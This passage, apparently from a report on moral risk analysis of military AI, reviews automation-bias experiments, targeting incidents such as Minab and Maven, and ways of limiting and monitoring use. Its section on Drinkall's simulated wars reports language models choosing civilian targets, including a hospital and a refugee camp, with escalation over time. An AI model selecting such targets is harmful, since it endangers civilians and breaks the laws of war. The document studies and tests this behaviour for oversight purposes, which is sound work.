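- *Following the guidelines* depended on one expert, who judged each patient separately. Some participants seem to have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward in order to keep a bed for someone worse. The expert's scheme would count this as a violation even if it saved a life.
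- *Matching personal values* detected nothing. The average scores were close to zero in every round, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the last result to their method. They had asked participants whether factors such as age or marital status should affect who gets a bed, and they think such questions don't make people reflect deeply enough. Participants may also have had no strong views on marital status, or symptoms may have determined most decisions. In any case, an analyst shouldn't assume that values collected on a form will predict what people do.

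*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a third experiment, with a similar result on autonomy. In simulated firefighting, 72 people worked with software that allocated decisions to itself or to the person. Participants had more moral trust in the software, agreed with it more and had more meaningful human control when the software was less autonomous.

These results raise doubts about TNO's advice to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance. Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves write that prior control seems to contribute little to meaningful human control. But the hospital experiments tested only a limited form of prior control, in which participants answered a few questions about age and marital status. A captain who spends a week writing orders for when the radio link is lost, and tries them out on twenty imaginary boats, exercises much more control.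 The experiments suggest that the captain should see how the vessel would act on those orders before it sails.

### Following bad advice

*Automation bias* is relying too heavily on automated advice. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, then received a suggestion from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

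Horowitz and Kahn found that the effect of experience followed a curve, as they had expected. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the strongest background. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. But only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly, so the upper end of the curve depends mostly on how often people had used AI or heard about it.

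*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone practised on five aircraft, then classified ten more by comparing the wings and tail with a guide, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right or wrong. They measured over-reliance only for the easier aircraft, where respondents could check the advice themselves.

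| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and respondents' background in AI and beliefs about it. On this estimate, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots were common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more diligent than the rest. With two possible answers, the public's practice score was hardly better than guessing, and people who are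 guessing have little reason to resist advice.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That trust would be sensible if the description were true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer on the frigate who sees "fully tested" on a screen might defer in the same way, even if the contractor had never tested the classifier on crowded boats.

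The results on aversion are harder to use. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of all AI-advised trials. About half the advice was correct, so they kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten trials where the advice was right. Distrust alone can't plausibly explain a rate that high, and it probably includes many people whose first answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust from other reasons for not switching.

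The experiment also tested only one kind of over-reliance, which is wrongly acting on advice. It didn't test whether people fail to act when they should because no advice came. An officer on the frigate would make this error if he or she stopped watching the radar because the alarm was silent. More accurate software could make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

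Experiments like these can improve the estimates in a risk assessment. The earlier calculation for the guard vessel assumed that the officer rejected nine in ten wrong alarms, which resulted in attacks on 0.39 civilian boats per 200 contacts. If officers accepted wrong alarms as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, the figure would be 0.32, but at the public's rate it would be 0.71. Identifying boats at night is a different task from identifying aircraft from a drawing, so the navy would have to measure the rate with its own crews. It could do this simply by inserting false alarms into an exercise and counting how many the officers accept.

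### Language models in simulated wars

When decision support software uses a large language model, an analyst can also test the model without human participants. Drinkall (2025) did this for target selection in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. The method builds on a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had language models play nations in a crisis and scored how far the models escalated it.

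In each of Drinkall's simulations, one model played six invented nations in a 14-turn air conflict. On every turn, each nation read a summary of events, wrote down its reasoning and chose three actions from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The other actions included cyber operations and messages to other nations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

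Four metrics summarise the results. Two count the civilian and dual-use strikes per simulation. The others use a casualty value for each target, which Drinkall calculated as the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks on similar places. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The mean casualty value is

mean = (sum of the values of all civilian and dual-use strikes) / (number of those strikes),

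and the maximum takes the worst strike in each simulation and averages these over all simulations.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations with a civilian strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
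| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models chose targets that the principle of distinction forbids attacking. The legality of the dual-use strikes is less clear, since attacking a bridge that soldiers use can be lawful. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the others to attack civilians at least once. In the number of civilian strikes, only its difference from Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilians.

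Each simulation had 252 actions (six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. However, these strikes came in clusters, and each model averaged about five in the simulations that had any. The models therefore differed in how often they began to attack civilians, but not much in how many attacks followed. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, but most of its simulations had none and a few had several.

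The mean casualty value needs similar care. A model that attacks one refugee camp and nothing else scores 86. If it also attacks 20 bridges, the expected deaths rise from 86 to 186, but the score falls to about 9 because the average now includes 20 less deadly strikes. Comparisons between models should therefore include total casualties as well.

Drinkall acknowledges other limits. Offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged violence, and the simulation left out random events and uncertain information. Most importantly, no human players went through the same scenario. Military officers given the same list and 14 turns might have attacked fewer civilian targets or more. The results also describe only three models, which their developers have since replaced. A ministry that wants to know how its current software behaves would need to run the test again with the instructions and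 safeguards its staff use.

### What these tests add to the analysis of decision support

This kind of test can find problems that a list of decision points would miss. The mean casualty value rose during the simulations for all three models, so a reviewer who looked only at the early recommendations would have underestimated the danger. Drinkall also distinguishes this approach from tests of whether a model refuses unlawful orders. A model could refuse every unlawful order and still propose a hospital when asked for a list of targets.

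The frigate's navy could also use the method to test software that recommends each morning how large the outer circle around the ship should be. It could simulate 14 days with occasional false alarms and see whether the circle keeps growing. Each increase might look like reasonable caution, but by the second week the fishermen could have nowhere left to fish.

A small number of simulations can miss rare failures. A model that attacks civilians in one simulation in ten would have a 4% chance of completing 30 simulations without attacking any (0.9³⁰). The navy would need about 300 simulations to have a similar chance of catching a model that does so once in a hundred. Computer time costs much less than officers' time, so this is one of the few methods an analyst can practically use to look for rare failures.

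Drinkall's models acted for their nations directly, whereas support software makes recommendations to a person, so an analyst has to combine the two kinds of experiment. Suppose that software proposes an unlawful target in one of every 200 recommendations and that officers mistakenly accept 8% of those targets. Then one recommendation in 2,500 leads to an unlawful attack, which at 1,000 recommendations a day means two unlawful attacks every five days. These rates are invented, and multiplying them assumes that officers are equally likely to accept any bad proposal. In practice they will catch the obvious ones, so the analyst should measure how often officers accept the kinds of errors the software really makes.

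### How far simulated stakes carry over to combat

Participants in a simulation know that nobody will die. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that patients shown on cards, with a photograph and a few lines of text, didn't arouse the feelings that make people take a moral choice seriously. They suggest using film clips or actors instead. Their participants did have some reason to care, because they took part in February 2021, when the Dutch feared that hospitals might soon have to ration beds. In the 2021 study, the health professionals rated the realism of the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100. No soldier has given a comparable rating to the aircraft task, which asked people to study wing shapes on a screen.

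It isn't clear in which direction real combat would change the results. Horowitz and Kahn note that people tend to become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so an officer who might kill someone may check more carefully than a cadet who earns a few bonus points. But they expect time pressure to increase automation bias, and combat adds fear and lack of sleep.

Some findings depend less on the stakes than others. A camera 70 cm off the floor can't see over a sofa in a test or in a war, and a soldier under fire will know no more than a test participant about a robot that is out of sight. Findings about what people choose are less certain, and for these, failures in the laboratory are better evidence than successes. If health professionals in a quiet room have no time to read an explanation, a watch officer with twelve boats approaching probably won't read one. But a cadet who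 rejects bad advice in a ten-minute survey might still accept it at four in the morning, after an earlier attack has killed friends.

A navy could narrow the gap between simulated and real missions by testing its crews at sea. It could disconnect the gun, hire local skippers to approach the frigate, and hold the trial on the third night of an exercise, without telling the watch officer which alarms are false. The officer would be tired and facing real boats, and a wrong order would be embarrassing but still wouldn't kill anyone.

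## Incidents and the record of systems in use

Armed forces have used automated targeting in combat since the 1980s, and investigators have documented some of its failures in detail. For each failure, an analyst can ask what the moral decision was, who or what made it, and what information and time were available. The answers help the analyst judge whether a scenario walkthrough, a hazard analysis or a panel would have identified the problem beforehand.

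### Automated air defence

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain had to choose between the safety of the ship and that of whoever was in the plane.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane correctly. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent the signal of an Iranian fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*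 that later inquiries blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

The display made the error easier to make. The large screens in the control room didn't show altitude, so a sailor had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier readings. A hazard analysis of the captain's order to fire would probably have found this problem. The navy had foreseen that airliners would cross the area, since the crew had a timetable. A sailor checked the timetable for the flight but missed it.

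Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Britain's inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide and no direct contact with its headquarters, and that the plane's identification signal had probably failed. It also criticised the software's criteria for recognising such missiles as too broad. Whoever set those criteria had already made much of the decision to fire, although the crew formally made it.

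The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be about friendly aircraft. An analyst could have done this calculation before the war. The board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, which made them less likely to question an alarm.

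The sortie count includes the flights on which nothing went wrong, so it can be used to calculate a loss rate. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. For most other weapons, outsiders know about some of the disasters but not how often armed forces used the weapon without one.

### Kabul, 2021

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. American officers believed that Ahmadi's white Toyota carried a bomb for an attack on the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans three days earlier. People watched the car by drone for about eight hours, and AI had no known part in the decision to strike.

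The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying it out. The officers expected an attack, so ordinary errands looked like preparations for one. Drone video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile launch, but the people watching missed this. Said found no violation of the law and recommended measures to counter confirmation bias.

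The Kabul case weakens the assumption that a person with enough time will decide well. The officers had more than a hundred times as long as the captain of the Vincennes, but they too interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. A scenario walkthrough with Afghan aid workers could have helped, because they would have known many innocent reasons to drive round Kabul loading containers into a car. Giving one officer the job of arguing that the driver was harmless would also have helped.

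### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the system to him anonymously. They said that early in the war officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding it correct about 90% of the time. According to the officers, the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter.

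The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said that it assesses proportionality for each attack and doesn't carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm.

If the officers' figures are right, checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. On these figures, the important moral decisions were to accept that error rate and to set the civilian casualty limits, and senior people made both before any officer saw a name. Analysts doing a hazard analysis would have listed both decisions. They would also have asked what else the officers could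 learn in 20 seconds, because checking the target's sex catches almost none of the errors when nearly all the names belong to men.

The two accounts may describe the same software, because a database that ranks people can serve as a target list if nobody examines its output. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the dispute, but the military hasn't published any.

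### Project Maven before Iran

The United States has its own system for finding targets, Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Its software recognises objects in pictures and video, and a platform built by the company Palantir combines the results with other intelligence.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Three farm workers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results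 of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, as its designers intended, but it couldn't show the commander who was inside. The men might have been safer if nobody had noticed them, so better detection created a new moral decision. People doing a walkthrough would probably have found this case if they had asked who else drives through Barisha at night.

Maven's record on recognising objects is also mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then, but a risk analyst would still want separate accuracy figures for each condition in which a commander might rely on it.

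The monitoring group Airwars has tried to measure the effect on civilians in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures for alleged US strikes:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
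| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Neither increase is necessarily due to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous either. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that even the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

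The Pentagon has occasionally revealed more. After strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first such statement about individual strikes. There were reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

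### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Its commander in the region testified that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security describes reports that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated target coding.

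The building stood next to the base, and US military intelligence had listed it for years as part of the base. The error could have come to light at several points:

- *A note in 2019.* An American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, gives this account in a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.
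- *Satellite pictures.* For almost ten years, images had shown new walls and entrances that separated the school from the base.
- *The internet.* The school had a website and years of online activity, according to a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.
- *Automatic warnings.* Alerts in the platform for developing targets told users to verify old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to sources quoted by Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
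- *Specialist staff.* Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported. Kalinin adds that nobody from the team checked the site.

AI's part in the strike is less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. Both accounts can be true, because a commander can approve a recommendation without examining it. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly.

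Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues instead that reviewers with only outdated information, and no older pictures to compare, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of ignored warnings, unless the warnings reached commanders but not the reviewers. The Pentagon could clear this up by releasing its investigation.

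On the available evidence, the error began in a database long before the war, and the software carried it into a target list. Kalinin reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing proves its software caused the strike. If both accounts are right, those staff relied on a check that the company didn't think it was providing. This is another example of the problem of many hands. An analyst who recorded each handover would have asked who was responsible for finding outdated entries.

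If Cohen's sources are right, people made the moral decision when they accepted old intelligence to have enough targets ready at the start of the war. They had more time than the captain of the Vincennes, because the school was a fixed site that planners could have checked in any year since 2019. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the US military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

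The pace of the campaign made checking harder. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about one every four minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

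Some checks would still have taken little time. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If such a check had flagged one in twenty of 13,000 targets, it would have produced 650 cases. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken less than three hours a day.

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. But it can't correct the official database, so a wrong entry stays until a person changes it. Commanders can presumably ignore the new flags, as they reportedly ignored the old alerts.

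### Drones that finish an attack alone

Ukraine and Russia both use small attack drones that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. Typically, a pilot chooses a target on a video screen, then software locks onto it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 400 metres in 20 seconds.

In this mode the drone resembles the guided torpedo, since a person has chosen the target, and the choice is very recent. Much less can change in those 20 seconds than in the seven years between the analyst's note and the strike on Minab, but a soldier might still surrender, or the software might lose a tank behind some trees and lock onto an ambulance. A hazard analysis of the lock would list both cases. The designers could then have the drone abort if it loses its target, though this would also stop some attacks that would have succeeded.

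Letting the drone find its own targets would leave far more to the software. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a practical reason for keeping a pilot, and it will weaken as the software improves, so an analyst should repeat the analysis when an update makes automatic search worthwhile.

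An autonomous weapon may already have attacked people. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. News outlets called this the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

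The panel described what the drone was programmed to do, but it didn't establish that anyone had used the autonomous mode in a particular attack or identify anyone the drone had killed. The chief executive of its manufacturer, STM, said the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. It might be impossible to tell from wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target, because a drone that flies itself into a target looks much the same afterwards in either case. An analyst should treat the case as a warning that autonomous attacks can happen without leaving proof, and shouldn't use it to estimate how often they happen.

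### Forecast issues and issues that occurred

The table compares the cases in which known people died with what the forward-looking methods might have found. The Gaza row relies on the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | What went wrong | Method likely to list it | Check that already existed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | Crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | Hazard analysis of the displays | Airline timetable and radio warnings |
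| Patriot | Software took a friendly aircraft for a missile | Hazard analysis with base rates | Identification signals |
| Kabul | Officers took errands for an attack | Walkthrough with local people | Hours of drone video |
| Barisha | Commander attacked a vehicle without knowing who was in it | Walkthrough of the area at night | Commander's approval |
| Gaza | Officers approved names in seconds | Experiment on how often officers accept wrong names | Officer's review of each name |
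| Minab | Commanders relied on an old database entry | Hazard analysis of how corrections reach planners | Alerts about old intelligence |

In every row, the armed force already had a check that could have prevented the deaths. Somebody had roughly foreseen the general problem, but the check failed when people were hurried or sure of what they would find. The record therefore suggests that analysts should spend less time extending the list of issues and more time testing whether each safeguard works. For example, an alert that a commander can dismiss needs its own hazard analysis, starting with who may dismiss it and who learns of the dismissal.

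Hindsight makes this comparison too favourable to the methods. Someone who already knows that farm workers were on a road can easily say that a walkthrough would have included them. An analysis of the same raid might have listed 200 other situations that never arose, and the commander might have read none of them. In a fairer test, researchers would give analysts the planning documents for several past operations without telling them which ones had ended badly. The researchers could then count how many of the real problems the analysts ranked near the top.

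The record also omits most of the moral issues that the methods forecast. None of these cases concerns a family's privacy or a fisherman's income, more likely because nobody investigates such harms than because they are rare. Journalists and inquiries look into deaths, particularly many deaths at once, so a moral issue's absence from the record isn't a reason to remove it from the list.

### Monitoring in service

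An armed force can build a better record by monitoring each system while it is in use. For the vessel that guards the frigate, the navy could collect:

- *Overrides*: how often officers reject an alarm, and how long they take. If rejections become rarer, the software may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking.
- *Near misses*: every case in which someone stopped an attack on a civilian boat at a late stage.
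- *Operators' doubts*: a few lines at the end of a watch, such as a note that a rolled-up net looks like a gun barrel on the thermal camera.
- *Civilian harm reports*: accounts from fishermen, families, hospitals and journalists, which are often the only way to learn that an apparently successful attack hit the wrong people.

The navy should also keep the raw data. Investigators could establish what happened on the Vincennes because Aegis recorded what its sensors detected, and they could compare this with the crew's recollections.

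Monitoring can then replace the guesses in the original analysis. The navy assumed that officers would wrongly accept one false alarm in ten. Suppose this estimate deserves as much weight as ten observed alarms. In the first three months, officers face 40 false alarms and accept eight, though someone notices each mistake before the gun fires. The new estimate is

(1 + 8) / (10 + 40) = 18%.

With 3.9 false alarms per 200 contacts, the expected number of wrong orders to fire rises from 0.39 to 0.70. Before anyone had died, the navy would have grounds to reconsider its acceptance of the risk. It could also add the rolled-up net to its scenarios.

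Several armed forces do parts of this. The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages, and in the last, analysts review all relevant satellite pictures and other intelligence. The Pentagon also publishes a yearly count of civilian deaths. The count for 2025 was 153, excluding people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Israel's General Staff has a fact-finding body that examines suspected violations. Under Britain's directive, a system that behaves outside its bounds must be taken out of service until officials have reviewed it. None of these forces appears to publish how often its operators override AI recommendations or come close to a wrongful attack.

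The American system broke down after Minab. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, which almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews from that investigation, so commanders who were still launching strikes couldn't learn from them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

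Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for their AI tools to have features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

A force that investigates only the strikes that draw complaints can't calculate its error rate, because nobody knows how many of the others also went wrong. It could estimate the rate by investigating a random sample of strikes as thoroughly as it investigates complaints. If it examined 100 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran and found no civilian harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 390 strikes. If it examined 1,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3%, or 39 strikes.

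## From findings to system design

The analysis of the vessel that guards the frigate has produced a list of decision points, several hazards, an estimate of how often the classifier is wrong, and doubts about how well a watch officer checks the classifier's alarms. The designers must turn each finding into a decision about the vessel. Some findings lead to limits on where and when the navy may use it, others to rules about who makes which decisions, and the rest to requirements for the gun, the screen or the crew's training.

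### Conditions of use

A company that builds a self-driving car specifies the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation is designed to work. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, and outside it the driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, extended the idea to morality. A *moral operational design domain* contains the conditions in which a system can operate and also ought to. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but that use lies outside its moral domain. In symbols:

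moral domain = (conditions in which the system works) ∩ (conditions in which its use is acceptable).

The domain should exclude sending the armed vessel at night into waters that refugees cross. Its thermal camera works at night, but the navy might find this use unacceptable. The domain should also exclude searching for a missing fisherman in thick fog, which would be acceptable, because the camera shows too little in those conditions.

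To specify the domain, designers describe the physical surroundings, such as shallows and harbour lights, and the ways people and machines meet there, such as a hail and its answer. They then use past cases, interviews and workshops to find the moral reasons that matter in that setting, and the moral risk analysis supplies many of these. For the vessel, the result might allow a live gun only when:

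- the vessel is within four miles of the frigate and away from the refugee route;
- the officer has a live picture and a working stop command;
- the camera can show what people on a deck are doing;
- no more than six unidentified boats are approaching for each officer on watch;
- the crew is ready to help survivors.

Each condition is reasonable, but together they may rule out most of the mission. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A captain who can use the gun one night in three will be tempted to interpret the conditions loosely, so the designers should estimate how often all five will hold before anyone approves the list.

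Limits on position are fairly easy to enforce. With *geofencing*, the vessel compares its position with a stored boundary, and the software locks the gun or turns the vessel back at the line. An enemy can jam or fake satellite positioning, so the vessel needs a second way to check where it is. *Envelope protection*, which comes from aviation, blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft outside its operating limits. The vessel's software could likewise block a firing command while another boat is in the line of fire.

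Moral limits are harder to program. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention mathematical guarantees that keep the probability of a bad outcome below a set level, but doubt that these would hold in the real world. They expect the boundaries of the domain to stay unclear, because moral considerations are hard to measure and people disagree about them. For example, a limit of six boats per officer is easy to program, but nothing morally important changes between the sixth boat and the seventh. People therefore have to judge when to depart from the written limits, and they have to know that they are responsible if they do.

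That freedom conflicts with envelope protection, which is meant to stop people from exceeding the limits. The vessel's designers could let anyone on watch stop the gun at any time, but require the captain's authority, a stated reason and a log entry to unlock it outside the domain.

### From Goalkeeper to an empty domain

Goalkeeper is a gun that can fire automatically to defend Royal Netherlands Navy ships against missiles. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use the automatic mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify. In *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) cite Goalkeeper as a system that is so predictable, and used in such a confined setting, that fairly simple rules may be enough.

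Goalkeeper's automatic mode is morally acceptable mainly because it is used in a narrow setting. Few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile, so speed is a good sign of a threat, and nobody is on board a missile. The Patriot batteries in Iraq also defended against missiles, but they shared the sky with thousands of friendly flights, and their criteria for identifying threats were too broad. A navy that wanted to use Goalkeeper's automatic mode in a busy strait would have to repeat the analysis.

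The same ship can also allow different amounts of autonomy for different tasks. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states what human control is required. On the frigate, one rule might let a gun fire at a missile by itself when the ship is in open water, and another might require an officer's order for every shot at a boat.

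Some systems are not acceptable under any conditions, so their domain is empty, which amounts to a ban. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply this to systems that can do great harm and are too unpredictable for people to control. A fictional example is the swarm of tiny drones that hunt people by their faces in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. An operator would have to know what such a drone does when its target stands among bystanders, resembles someone else or has a partly hidden face. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, think it unlikely that any operator could know this.

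Heyns's dignity objection also leaves the domain empty for weapons that select human targets themselves. Better engineering could make a drone predictable enough to meet the TNO concern, but Heyns's objection would apply however accurate the drone became.

Van Diggelen and colleagues generally prefer limiting the contexts in which a technology may be used to banning it entirely. They point out that a ban also gives up benefits and might expose soldiers to fire that a robot could have faced for them. Compliance with either rule would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a forbidden chemical in a shell, but they can't establish human control by examining a weapon, because that control also depends on people and circumstances.

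### Dividing the moral work

Within the permitted conditions, someone still has to make the moral decisions. A *team design pattern* is a reusable scheme for dividing tasks between people and machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues drew ten of them, marking which tasks are moral. In the simplest, a machine does a task that raises no moral issue, or a person does one that does. A person and a machine can also work on a moral task together, as when decision support software predicts the damage from a strike and an officer decides. The other patterns differ mainly in when a person decides and who notices that there is something to decide:

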